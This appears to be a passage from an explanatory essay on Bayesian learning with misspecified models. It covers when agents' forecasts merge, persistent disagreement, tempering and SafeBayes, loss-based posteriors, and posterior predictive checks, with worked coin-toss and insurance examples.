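if Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with probability one under Q

If Ann also rules out everything that Ben rules out, the same holds under P. Two agents with the same finite list always meet both conditions, because each gives every conjecture a positive prior and so rules out an event only if every conjecture on the list gives it probability zero.

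QuantEcon's proof follows the ratio Zₙ, which is the probability that Ben's law gave to the first n tosses divided by the probability that Ann's law gave them. Under Ann's law this ratio is a fair game, like the ticket price in Doob's argument, so it converges to some limit Z. The disagreement after n tosses is

dₙ = (Ann's expectation of |Z − Zₙ| after n tosses) ÷ 2Zₙ

The numerator goes to zero as the ratio settles, but the denominator doesn't, because under Ben's law the ratio has probability zero of falling to zero.

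Disagreement does not have to shrink with every observation. In one of QuantEcon's examples, with five possible outcomes, disagreement starts at 0.2. After the first observation, it rises to an average of 0.233 under one agent's probability distribution and 0.3 under the other's. The second observation removes it.

### Whose law guarantees the merging

Suppose Ann considers 0.25, 0.45 and 0.6 equally likely as the coin's chance of heads, while Ben considers only 0.25 and 0.6. Ben rules out everything that Ann rules out, so he is certain that their forecasts will merge. Ann gives merging a probability of only two thirds, because she thinks there is one chance in three that the value is 0.45, which Ben could never learn. If the coin is fair, Ann ends up at 0.45 and Ben at 0.6, so their forecasts do not merge, even though Ben was certain they would.

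We can also let Q be the true law instead of a second agent's. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, describe both readings. When Q is the true law, an agent's forecasts merge with the truth if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's own law. The paper also shows that the converse holds if the agent gives every finite record a positive probability.

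A simple way to meet the condition comes from game theory, where Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used it in 1993 to study players who learn about one another's strategies. An agent's law P contains a grain of truth if

P = εQ + (1 − ε)R

where Q is the true law, R is any other law, and ε is greater than zero. An event to which P gives probability zero must then have probability zero under Q as well. For a finite list, having the true law on the list is enough. If the tosses are independent and the true chance of heads is missing from a list of fixed chances, the condition fails completely. The share of heads settles at a value that the agent had ruled out, so the distance between the agent's forecasts and the true ones is 1 at every date.

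Kalai and Lehrer (1992) also studied weaker senses of merging. Weak merging requires forecasts to converge only for the next observation, or for some fixed number of observations ahead. In QuantEcon's main example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.65, and two agents spread their priors over all values between 0 and 1, one expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. Neither gives positive probability to exactly 0.65, so neither has a grain of truth, and each agent's forecast of the entire future stays at distance 1 from the true one. Yet both agents' forecasts for the next toss converge to 0.65. After 600 simulated tosses, these forecasts differ from each other by about 0.01, while the agents' forecasts of the entire future still differ by 0.23.

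A finite list that leaves out 0.65 wouldn't give even weak merging with the truth, because the forecast for the next toss would never converge to 0.65. The two agents could still converge on each other, depending on their lists.

### The same list with one closest conjecture

Suppose the coin is fair, but Ann and Ben both think its probability of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Ann gives each value a prior of 0.25. Ben gives 0.3 a prior of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01.

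Each toss adds the same log likelihood ratio to Ann's log posterior odds as to Ben's, so the difference between their log odds never changes. But as both log odds grow, that difference corresponds to a smaller and smaller difference in probability. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Ann gives 0.6 a probability of 0.999 and Ben gives it 0.89. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, both are above 0.999.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem can't explain this agreement, since the fair coin's law isn't absolutely continuous with respect to either agent's. The agents agree because both drift toward the closest conjecture, which is the same for both whatever their priors. Their forecasts merge in the strong sense, for the entire future, but both are wrong, since they expect 60% of all later tosses to land heads. With this list, the agents would have come to agree whether or not they were right, so a third observer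 who knew only that their priors had been very different might mistakenly take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

### The same list with a tie

Now suppose the list is 0.25 and 0.75, and the coin is still fair. Ann initially gives 0.75 a probability of 0.9, and Ben gives it 0.1. Both are certain that their forecasts will merge, but the forecasts do not.

To prove this, let D be the number of heads minus the number of tails so far. As in the earlier tie, the tosses multiply the odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by 3^D, so Ann's odds are 9 × 3^D and Ben's are 3^D ÷ 9. The disagreement dₙ equals the difference between their posteriors for 0.75. It can't be larger, because both forecasts are averages of the same two conjectures, and it can't be smaller, because the share of heads is certain to settle at 0.75 under one conjecture and certain not to under the other.

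Ann and Ben each give probability one to the coin's bias being either 0.75 or 0.25. If it is 0.75, D grows without limit and both their posteriors for 0.75 go to 1. If it is 0.25, D falls without limit and both go to 0. The difference between their posteriors vanishes in both cases, so each of them is certain that dₙ goes to zero.

Under the fair coin, however, D is a random walk without drift, which returns to zero infinitely often with probability one. Whenever D is zero, 3^D is 1, so Ann and Ben are back at their priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and they forecast heads with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Their disagreement therefore returns to 0.8 infinitely often and can't converge to zero. The same argument works for any two different priors on this list.

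Most of the time Ann and Ben agree closely, because the shared evidence pushes their posteriors to the same extreme. With ten more heads than tails, both give 0.75 a probability above 0.999. The chance that their posteriors differ by more than 0.01 is about 5.6% after 10,000 tosses and 0.6% after a million. Pomatto and colleagues define merging so that a sizeable disagreement at any given date only has to become less likely as the dates get later. Ann and Ben merge by this definition under the fair coin. They don't merge by Blackwell and Dubins's definition, which requires the disagreement to disappear for good along almost every run of tosses.

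### Different lists

Ann's list is 0.25 and 0.6, and Ben's is 0.35 and 0.9. If the coin is fair, Ann's beliefs settle on 0.6 and Ben's on 0.35, because the divergence of 0.35 is 0.047, far below that of 0.9. Their forecasts for the next toss end up 0.25 apart and stay there.

With equal priors, Ann starts out expecting heads with probability 0.425 and Ben with probability 0.625. The evidence reverses their disagreement and widens it, so Ann ends up expecting more heads than Ben does. The distance between their forecasts of the entire future is 1 from the start and never changes, because Ann is certain that the share of heads will settle at 0.25 or 0.6 and Ben is certain that it won't.

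Agents with different lists can still come to agree. If one agent's list is 0.3 and 0.6 and the other's is 0.6 and 0.9, both would end up at 0.6. If the data are independent and each agent has a single closest conjecture, their forecasts converge to each other exactly when those conjectures make the same predictions.

All of this assumes that the agents see the same data. When actions affect the data, even two agents with the same list of conjectures can end up with different beliefs. For example, two copies of the firm with two resting points could start from the same prior, see different early data by chance, and produce different amounts forever.

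### Agreeing about the data but not about what lies behind them

People often care less about future data than about an underlying state that the data are supposed to reveal. Suppose the state is either A or B, and signals *a* and *b* point to A and B respectively but are sometimes wrong. If 70% of the signals are *a*, the state may be A with signals that are right 70% of the time, or B with signals that are right 30% of the time. These two conjectures predict the same data, so no number of signals changes the odds between them. Two agents who start with different odds can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the state forever. As Liang points out, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers only the forecasts.

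Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that the problem can be large even when people are nearly sure how reliable the signals are. To put numbers on their main example, suppose Ann thinks the signals are right about 70% of the time and Ben thinks 75%. Each is 99% sure of being correct to within one percentage point and spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible rates. Ann starts with a probability of 1/3 for state A, and Ben with 2/3.

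| Long-run share of *a* | Ann's probability for A | Ben's probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| 75% | 1/3 | nearly 1 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If 70% of the signals are *a*, Ann concludes that the state is A, because her only other explanation is that the signals are right 30% of the time, which she considers about 5,000 times less likely. Ben expected the signals to be right 75% of the time and finds rates of 70% and 30% equally surprising, so he treats the signals as uninformative and keeps his prior of 2/3. If 75% of the signals are *a*, Ben concludes that the state is A and Ann keeps her prior. Before seeing any signals, each is 99% sure of learning the state and 99% sure that the other won't.

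Ann and Ben will still end up at least about a third apart, however close their expected rates are and however small their doubts, provided that the ranges they consider likely don't overlap. If both had no doubts about the signals and agreed on their reliability, they would be certain to agree in the end.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every model with known signal reliabilities has a nearby model in which the agents are very slightly uncertain about those reliabilities and their disagreement lasts. Only some small doubts have this effect. In one standard family of examples, it depends on how quickly an agent's probability falls off away from the reliability it expects. If the probability falls like a power of the distance, some disagreement remains as the uncertainty shrinks to zero, but if it falls exponentially, as with a Gaussian distribution, the disagreement vanishes along with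 the uncertainty. They also find that when the uncertainty is small enough, the agents come close to agreement and stay there for a long time before their beliefs separate, so an observer who stopped watching during that time would conclude that their beliefs had merged.

Agents who doubt their instruments are in some ways more reasonable than agents who don't. Finding nuclear residue at three sites would be strong evidence that a country has a secret weapons program. If inspectors found it everywhere they looked, most people would begin to suspect the instruments. An agent certain that the instruments are reliable can't suspect them, so it becomes ever surer of the weapons program. Doubt about the instruments also allows agents to disagree about the program.

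### Groups with different wrong models

Two agents can also disagree permanently about a state when each is certain how to read the evidence but they read it differently. Suppose half of all news reports about a policy are favorable. Ann thinks that 55% would be favorable if the policy worked and 25% if it failed. Ben thinks that 75% would be favorable if it worked and 45% if it failed. Ann's closest conjecture is therefore that the policy works, and Ben's is that it fails. If both start out undecided, then after 50 reports, half of them favorable, Ann's odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it works, and Ben's are about 1,000 to 1 that it fails. Yet their forecasts that the next report will be favorable, 55% and 45%, are only ten points apart.

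Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, give a general criterion for where beliefs end up when people have different wrong models, including conditions for what they call entrenched disagreement. The test is a version of the drift calculation for a single agent. We suppose that each group is nearly certain of its own answer and work out how the data would move its log odds, using that group's own model. The disagreement can last if every group's log odds move further toward its own answer. This is easy to check in the news example because the reports don't depend on what anyone believes. In social learning, where people learn from one another's choices, the groups' beliefs affect the data, so the test has to use the choices people would make while they disagree. Bohren and Hauser apply their criterion to partisan bias, overreaction to evidence and people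 who misjudge how others reason. An analyst can also use it to tell when it is safe to replace a mixed population with a single typical agent.

If Ann and Ben talked about how to read the reports, they might come to agree, though not necessarily on the right answer. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study people who tell each other both their beliefs and their interpretations, meaning the data they would expect under each hypothesis. In every period, each person takes a weighted average of other people's interpretations and, separately, of their beliefs, then updates on a private observation by Bayes' rule. The interpretations converge to a common one, which is close to those of the most influential people. In the long run, everyone's belief concentrates on the hypothesis that is closest, under this common interpretation, to the average of everyone's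 data, weighted by the influence of each person's beliefs. A single Bayesian agent with the common interpretation would learn the same thing from the averaged data.

In the running example, two communities are deciding whether a vaccine works. In each, 70% of people are vaccinated. The table gives the share of severe cases that occur among vaccinated people.

| | Community 1 | Community 2 | Both, after sharing |
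|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 70% | 30% | 45% (weighted average) |
| Expected if the vaccine works | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| Expected if it doesn't | 70% | 80% | 79% |

Community 2 has more influence over both beliefs and interpretations, and its own data favor the vaccine. If the communities share only their beliefs, both conclude that the vaccine works, though the evidence builds up slowly, at about 0.03 nats per period. If they also share interpretations, both conclude that it doesn't work, and the evidence builds up about ten times faster. This happens because Community 2's demanding standard for a working vaccine spreads to Community 1, where it makes the local data count about four times as heavily against the vaccine.

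No single answer is right in this example, because the vaccine works in one community and not in the other. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides also consider populations with one true hypothesis. If everyone starts with an interpretation of that hypothesis that fits their own data exactly, sharing interpretations can't improve what they learn, and it can mislead them when their data differ. If some people misread their own data, sharing can lead everyone to the truth or away from it, depending on whose interpretation dominates. In the model, a bad fit to the data never leads people to revise an interpretation, so the model probably overstates how long a poor one would survive.

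### Do merging theorems make belief objective?

Philosophers have argued about merging because Bayesian probabilities are personal, which critics say makes them too subjective for science. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, attribute the usual reply to Leonard Savage's 1954 work and to later defenders such as John Earman. On this view, differences between people's priors matter only for a time, because people whose priors are similar enough reach a consensus as they see the same evidence.

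For a finite list, "similar enough" means having the same conjectures, since different lists rule out different events. So by the theorem, the weights on the conjectures don't matter in the long run, but the choice of list does. When every conjecture on the list is false and exactly one is closest to the true law, the defenders' claim about priors holds even under the true law, a result that goes beyond the theorem. But the agents then agree on a false conjecture, so agreement between people is a poor substitute for objectivity in any stronger sense.

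The theorems show that agents will almost certainly agree, but only according to the agents' own probabilities, a weakness Earman himself pointed out in 1992. Gordon Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) turns this into an objection to Bayesianism. A Bayesian agent must be certain that it will converge to the truth on any question the data could settle. Belot argues that this makes arrogance a requirement of rationality, because for many agents the data sequences on which they would fail to converge are, in a topological sense, typical.

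Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that the worry largely disappears if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. The agent then needs to be only highly confident, not certain, that it will be close to the truth. This seems a fair answer for an agent with a widely spread prior, but it helps little when the agent has only a short list of conjectures. In the tie between 0.25 and 0.75, Ann and Ben can calculate that after 100 tosses they will very probably be close to the truth and to each other. They base this on the same two false conjectures, so replacing certainty with high confidence doesn't correct the calculations.

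Another complaint is that the theorem doesn't specify how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins, with biases drawn from one agent's prior, and after 2,000 tosses the average distance between the two agents' forecasts was still 0.30. Disagreement shrinks much faster, at an exponential rate, when the agents share a finite list of conjectures and a single one is closest to the truth.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up in the same way as those of finitely many. This assumption is part of ordinary probability theory but not of Savage's axioms. Pomatto and colleagues show that without it, two agents can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions and disagree forever. For instance, an agent might average two opinions that give the same probability to every finite record but differ about endless ones, so no amount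 of data would favor either opinion over the other.

Pomatto and colleagues find that the same assumption matters for exposing false experts. Suppose an expert who knows nothing chooses forecasts strategically to pass a test. If the expert may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, they have a strategy for passing any test that honest experts would very probably pass. If the tester accepts only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, some tests can expose the expert.

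In other work, Nielsen and Stewart argue that the theorems don't protect even perfectly rational agents from polarization. If two agents don't rule out the same events, shared evidence can drive their opinions as far apart as possible. Ann and Ben were in this position when she considered 0.25, 0.45 and 0.6 possible and he considered only 0.25 and 0.6. The distance between their forecasts of the entire future starts at 1/3, then goes to 0 if the coin is 0.25 or 0.6 and to 1 if it is 0.45. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly. A defender can reply that Ben was wrong to exclude 0.45, but Bayes' rule doesn't specify which conjectures he should consider.

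Agreement between any two people also doesn't ensure agreement across a whole community. Suppose a community shares the list 0.3 and 0.6 and contains every prior that gives both values some probability. If the coin is fair, any two members eventually agree, but after any number of tosses, someone with an extreme enough prior is still nearly certain of 0.3. Stewart and Nielsen report a condition, due to Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, that prevents this. If everyone's law is an average of the same finite set of laws, all of which rule out the same events, then the largest disagreement in the community goes to zero, because no two members can be further apart than the most distant pair in that set. As with two agents, the guarantee holds under the members' own laws.

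Stewart and Nielsen extend the result to people who are unsure what they have observed, such as someone who sees a coin toss in poor light and becomes 80% confident that it landed heads. Such people can update by Jeffrey conditioning, a generalization of Bayes' rule that starts from the new probabilities of the possible observations. Huttegger had shown that the opinions of two such people still merge if they give the observations the same new probabilities and meet some further conditions, including that they don't expect their probabilities to change in any particular direction.

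## Judge whether the closest conjecture is good enough to act on

Even when several agents settle on the same closest conjecture, it may lead them all to the wrong decision. The KL divergence measures how far a conjecture's whole distribution is from the true one, but a decision may depend on only part of that distribution.

Suppose each period has three possible outcomes, and the third is a loss that the agent can insure against. A unit of cover costs 0.07 and pays 1 if the loss occurs. The agent has two conjectures, A and B.

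| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 (loss) | KL divergence | Buy cover at 0.07? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | Yes |
| Conjecture A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.022 | No |
| Conjecture B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.093 | Yes |

The agent comes to believe A, because B misjudges the two common outcomes so badly. Under A, a unit of cover is worth only 0.05, so the agent declines it and gives up an average gain of 0.03 per unit. An agent that believed B would buy it. Learning causes this mistake, because with equal priors the agent initially puts the probability of a loss at 0.075 and buys cover. It stops buying once it is more than 60% sure of A, and after 100 typical observations the odds on A are about 1,200 to 1.

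By Pinsker's inequality, if a conjecture has divergence d, the error in its probability for any event is at most √(d/2). For a conjecture of 0.6 and a fair coin, this limit is 0.101, and the actual error is 0.1. But an error within this limit can still be disastrous when the event is rare and very harmful. If a disaster has a 1% chance but only a 0.1% chance under a conjecture, the divergence is just 0.014, less than that of 0.6 from the fair coin.

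For some purposes, the closest conjecture is the right one to use. John Kelly's 1956 work on betting implies that if a gambler divides all their wealth among the outcomes in proportion to a conjecture's probabilities, their long-run growth rate falls short of the best possible rate by exactly the KL divergence. The closest conjecture can also be the right one for minimizing squared error. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) explains that if an agent considers all linear models with Gaussian noise of constant variance, the closest one has the smallest average squared error. Its noise variance equals that error, so an agent that adopts this model will know how accurate its predictions are on average.

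### Why belief abandons a better average

A weighted average of conjectures can predict better than any single one. If an agent watching the fair coin gives 0.3 a weight of one third and 0.6 a weight of two thirds, its forecast for the next toss is 0.5. But if these weights are its prior, updating still shifts nearly all the weight to 0.6 over many tosses, so its forecasts get worse.

These weights don't express a belief that the coin is fair. They express uncertainty about which of two biased coins the agent is watching, and the tosses provide evidence on that question. Jewson (2026), in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes another way to write Bayes' rule that makes the problem easier to see. On a finite list, the posterior is the set of weights q that minimizes

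the sum over all conjectures C of q(C) × (−log likelihood of C) + the sum over all C of q(C) × log(q(C) ÷ prior of C)

The first sum is the average loss of the conjectures, each scored separately, and it grows with the number of observations. The second keeps the weights near the prior. With weights of one third and two thirds, the conjectures lose an average of 0.736 nats per toss, while 0.6 alone loses 0.714. The averaged forecast loses only 0.693, but the formula doesn't include that loss. As the tosses accumulate, the first sum dominates, and all the weight goes to 0.6.

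A better average might not fix the decision either. The best average of A and B in the insurance example gives A a weight of about 84%. Its divergence is 0.020, slightly less than A's, but it puts the chance of a loss at 0.058, so an agent using it would still decline the cover.

### A non-Bayesian rule that finds the best average

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior after each observation:

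new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

Psychologists proposed this rule in the 1960s to describe how people underreact to evidence. Bervoets and colleagues let γ shrink as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n, which fits evidence that people underreact more as they see more evidence. They prove that the agent's forecast then converges with probability one to the average of its conjectures that is closest to the true law. If some average equals the true law, the forecasts become correct. If one of the conjectures is the true law, the agent learns it, as a Bayesian agent would.

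Suppose the coin is fair, the list is 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent gives 0.6 a probability of 2/3. Bayes' rule would raise this to 0.8 after heads and lower it to 0.533 after tails. These average exactly 2/3, so the belief has no tendency to move. If the agent gives 0.6 a probability of 0.9, the average posterior after one more toss is 0.892, and if it gives 0.6 a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.329. In both cases the belief tends to move toward 2/3. As γ shrinks, the random variation averages out and only this tendency remains.

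A Bayesian agent with a belief of 0.9 also has an average posterior of 0.892 after one more toss. But this agent takes full steps, which add up in the log odds, and the log odds still drift by 0.067 per toss in favor of the 0.6 conjecture.

With a small constant γ, the belief never settles, but it stays near the best average most of the time. Unlike the posterior under Bayes' rule, the belief also depends on the order and grouping of the data, so two observations can lead to a different belief if they arrive together than if they arrive one after the other.

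In another of their examples, Bervoets and colleagues consider an agent who thinks diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep. To simplify, suppose half of all people eat and sleep well and the other half do neither. The agent's two conjectures are that nearly everyone does both and that nearly everyone does neither. Diet and sleep are independent under each conjecture, but in an equal average of the two they are strongly correlated, as they are in reality. Bervoets and colleagues say the agent converges to the correct causal model, which seems too strong because the agent learns the correlation but not its cause. The agent would still give bad advice, because under both conjectures changing someone's diet doesn't affect their sleep.

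Whether the rule does better than Bayes' rule also depends on whether the agent needs to forecast or to understand. Suppose the state is X or Y, and a signal is high with probability 2/3 in state X and 1/3 in state Y. The agent wrongly thinks that these probabilities are 1/10 and 9/10. If the state is X, a Bayesian agent sees mostly high signals and becomes certain of Y. The cautious agent ends up giving X probability 7/24, or about 29%, because those weights make its forecast of a high signal exactly 2/3. It still puts most of its belief on the wrong state, but it would pay up to 0.29 for a ticket that pays 1 if the state is X, while the Bayesian would pay nothing.

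If the agent instead thinks that a high signal has probability 9/10 in state X and 1/10 in state Y, it exaggerates how informative the signals are but reads them in the right direction. A Bayesian agent then correctly becomes certain of X, while the cautious agent's belief in X stops at 17/24, or about 71%. Bervoets and colleagues conclude that their rule brings the agent closer to the true state only when Bayesian updating fails to find it. An agent that doesn't know whether it reads its signals in the right direction therefore can't tell which rule to use. The case for the cautious rule is stronger when the agent only needs to forecast the data.

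### Long lists on which Bayes' rule misses the best conjecture

On an infinite list, a Bayesian agent may never settle on the closest conjecture, even when it is the best one to act on. In the earlier labelling example from Grünwald and Langford, the best rule belongs to the closest conjecture and errs 20% of the time, but the agent can keep preferring a rule that errs almost 36% of the time. This can happen whatever prior the agent gives the closest conjecture, short of certainty.

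The list contains one good rule and infinitely many bad ones. On the hard inputs, which make up 72% of the total, each bad rule is right half the time, independently of the others. It is always right on the rest, so it errs 36% of the time overall. After 100 inputs, about 72 of them hard, roughly one bad rule in 2⁷² has been right on every hard input. The prior falls slowly along the list, so the first of these lucky rules has a prior of about 2⁻⁷². Its likelihood can be close to 1 because it has made no errors. The good rule has made about 20 errors, so its likelihood is about 2⁻⁷²·². Ignoring terms that matter relatively less as the data grow, the lucky rule is slightly ahead, and this lead grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Each lucky rule soon makes a mistake, but another replaces it.

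An agent can also combine all the rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of following the most probable one. Grünwald and Langford prove that, in a variant of the example, this agent can keep erring almost 25.9% of the time, which is still above 20%. They suspect that the gap can actually be as large as it is for the most probable rule.

A simpler method does find the best rule. It adds a penalty to each rule's observed error rate, which for m inputs is

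√((ln(1 ÷ prior) + ln m) ÷ 2m)

The lucky rule's penalty tends to about 0.5, far more than the good rule's error rate of 0.2. The good rule's penalty shrinks toward zero because its prior is fixed.

The failure depends on the list being infinite and on how slowly the prior falls along it. If the prior of the kth rule falls like 1/k² instead of roughly 1/k, the construction no longer works when the best rule errs 20% of the time. It still works when the best rule errs 5% of the time, but the agent then errs only about 7% of the time. With finitely many rules, there are eventually no lucky ones left, and the agent finds the good rule. Adding every average of the conjectures to an infinite list would also restore convergence. But Grünwald and Langford point out that the closest average may label inputs less accurately than the best single rule, so the agent could converge and still act badly.

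Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behavior in linear regression, one of the most common statistical methods. In their main experiment, a coin toss decides whether each data point is ordinary or has all its variables and its outcome equal to zero. At ordinary points, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four variables, plus noise. The agent considers models that use up to 50 variables and assume the same amount of noise at every point. The closest conjecture uses the right four variables with the right coefficients, so its predictions are the best possible.

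The zero points fit this conjecture perfectly, but they lead the agent to put most of its belief on models that include many irrelevant variables and predict badly. The agent also underestimates its errors. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the zero points and gave the noise the same variance everywhere, standard Bayesian updating worked very well.

Averaged together, the models with too many variables give forecasts with narrow margins at the zero points and wider margins elsewhere. This matches the uneven noise better than any single model on the list can, so the average has a high likelihood even though each model in it predicts badly. The repeating conjectures beat 0.6 in the earlier coin example for the same reason.

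Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), a longer report under the same title, gives the full results, averaged over 30 runs. The agent eventually recovers with 50 variables, but needs many more observations with 100. When the model of the noise is correct, adding irrelevant variables makes almost no difference. These results suggest that the agent would never recover with infinitely many variables, but the experiments can't prove it. Grünwald and van Ommen call the setup "evilly chosen", but they also found milder versions of the problem when the easy points had some noise and were not at zero. They cite later work in which their remedy clearly improved on standard updating for several real datasets.

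### Tempering the posterior

Their remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. The result is called a tempered posterior. With w = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and with w = 0 the agent never learns. In log odds, the rule is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio

On a finite list with one closest conjecture, a fixed power w doesn't change where belief ends up. The log odds drift in the same direction, but w times as fast. Bervoets and colleagues stress that a tempered agent, unlike one using their rule, still abandons the better average. In an exact tie, tempering makes each swing in the log odds smaller, but the swings continue without limit. The agent could avoid certainty only by lowering the power as data arrive. For example, if the nth observation had a power of 1/n², the total evidence would stay finite.

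Raising the likelihood to a fixed power w below 1 makes the agent slower to become confident. The agent needs 1/w times as many observations to overcome a bad prior. It needs no more observations to overcome noise, because tempering shrinks the drift and the random variation by the same factor. With equal priors, the tempered agent always favors the same conjecture as the ordinary agent, but less strongly.

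Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 can prevent serious errors. In the earlier near-tie between 0.42 and 0.6, the chance that an ordinary agent gives the worse conjecture more than 99% probability peaks at about 15%. With a power of 0.1, that chance never exceeds about 0.07%. But the agent then needs about 6,200 tosses instead of 620 before the average drift brings it to 99% confidence in 0.42.

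On an infinite list, tempering can change the limit too. If the power is small enough, the tempered odds of the other conjectures against the closest one don't grow on average, much as in Frick and colleagues' test of stability. A group of bad conjectures then can't gain on the closest one merely because the group's average fits well. Grünwald and van Ommen show that at such a power, the tempered posterior is mathematically the same as an ordinary posterior on a modified list that contains the true law, so the classical convergence theorems apply. A finite list with a single closest conjecture always has such a power if every conjecture allows every outcome that can occur, but an infinite list may not.

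The right power depends on the true law, so the agent has to estimate it from data. Choosing the power that gives the best forecasts tends to select powers near 1, because averages of bad conjectures can forecast well. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, instead scores each conjecture separately and then averages the losses. For example, in the tie between 0.25 and 0.75, an equal average of the two conjectures has a loss of 0.693 nats per toss, while the average of their separate losses is 0.837.

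SafeBayes works as follows.

1. It takes a range of powers, which in the experiments was 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior before each observation.
3. It scores every conjecture on that observation and averages the losses, weighted by the tempered posterior.
4. It adds up these averages over all the data and selects the power with the lowest total.

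In a version of the regression experiment with 100 data points, the method selected a power of about 0.4. Across the experiments, it predicted far better than standard updating when the noise model was wrong, and almost as well when the noise model was right. The existing proof that the method converges requires bounded likelihood ratios, which Gaussian models don't have. The proof also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far instead of the latest one.

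Other methods choose a power that corrects the margins of error, which a false model usually gets wrong. As Jewson explains, they match the margins to how much the estimates vary across repeated samples, though a single power generally can't do this for every parameter at once. Bagged posteriors also address some of the overconfidence that a false model can cause.

### Scoring conjectures by the loss that matters

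Tempering still ranks conjectures by their likelihoods, so it can't help the agent that declines the insurance. For that the agent needs a different score. In the minimization formula for Bayes' rule, it can replace minus the log likelihood with any measure of loss. The resulting weights are proportional to

prior × e^(−w × total loss)

and statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior. On a finite list, belief then goes to the conjecture with the smallest average loss.

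People often update on a loss instead of the log-likelihood to reduce the influence of outliers. Suppose an instrument measures a quantity whose true value is 0. Nine readings in ten are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but one in ten comes from a fault and has a mean of 10. The agent considers only the values 0 and 1 and assumes Gaussian noise with variance 1. The average reading is 1, so ordinary updating shifts the log odds toward the wrong value, 1, by an average of 0.5 nats per reading. If the loss is the absolute error, a faulty reading counts for much less, and 0 has the lower average loss by about 0.23 per reading.

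Jewson calls this a new and fast-moving field. The review covers losses based on many alternatives to the KL divergence. Most of them lead to the true law if it is on the list, though learning is slower. According to the review, Agnoletto and colleagues (2025) derived a tempered posterior for regression by assuming only how the mean and variance of the data behave, without a full probability model. Marusic and colleagues (2025) gave Bayesian versions of outlier-resistant estimates a firmer basis, and Shen and colleagues and McLatchie and colleagues extended the minimization approach to prediction in the same year.

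A loss, unlike a log likelihood, has no natural scale. Measuring it in cents instead of dollars multiplies the loss by 100, which makes the agent far more confident without any new data. The agent therefore has to choose the weight w carefully, and Jewson notes that most methods again choose it by matching the variation across repeated samples.

In the insurance example, the agent could score each conjecture by the money it would have made by acting on it. Acting on A always earns nothing, while acting on B earns an average of 0.03 per unit of cover, so belief goes to B and the agent buys. The payoff from a unit of cover has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it takes 100 periods for the expected total gain to match one standard deviation of the total. The resulting belief also suits only this decision. If someone offered the agent a ticket for 0.4 that paid 1 on the first outcome, it would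 follow B and refuse, although the ticket would be worth 0.5.

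## Notice that the whole list is wrong, and decide whether to change it

An agent that scores its conjectures by the loss that matters is still choosing from its list, and it can't tell from the posterior that the whole list is bad. The posterior only compares the listed conjectures and always adds up to one, so it would be the same if every likelihood were a million times smaller.

To find out whether even its best conjecture fits, the agent has to compare that conjecture's predictions directly with the data. Suppose the agent with the list 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has seen 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, 500 of them heads. Its posterior for 0.6 is about 10⁻²⁹ below 1. But if 0.6 were right, the expected count would be 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5. The actual count is 6.5 standard deviations lower, and a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads would produce so few heads about once in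 ten billion such runs. The gap typically reaches two standard deviations after about 100 tosses.

### Checks against simulated data

The agent can make the same comparison for any feature of the data with a posterior predictive check, which Gelman and Shalizi (2010) describe in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. The agent draws a conjecture at random from its posterior, simulates a record as long as the real one, and calculates a summary of it, such as the number of heads. It repeats this many times and looks at where the real record's summary falls among the simulated ones. Statisticians call the share of simulated values at least as extreme as the real one a Bayesian p-value, though Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer to compare graphs.

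The result of a check depends on which summary of the data it compares. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, an agent that believes the coin is fair will find exactly the number of heads it expects. Counting how often an outcome repeats would expose the mistake, because the agent expects about 500 repeats in 1,000 tosses and there are none. A check can also miss an error because the posterior has already adapted to the data. If the agent's conjectures covered every chance of heads from 0 to 1, its simulated records would always have about as many heads as the real one, even if the coin's bias had drifted. Statisticians disagree about how serious this weakness is. Passing a check is good evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed it.

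Gelman and Shalizi give an example from a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. The first model assumed that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that this was wrong, because the earlier bias predicted the later bias well where the districts had stayed the same, but much less well where they had changed. Redistricting mainly reduced bias toward either party, which the first model could not have shown. The researchers noticed the problem before they had an alternative model to compare with the first.

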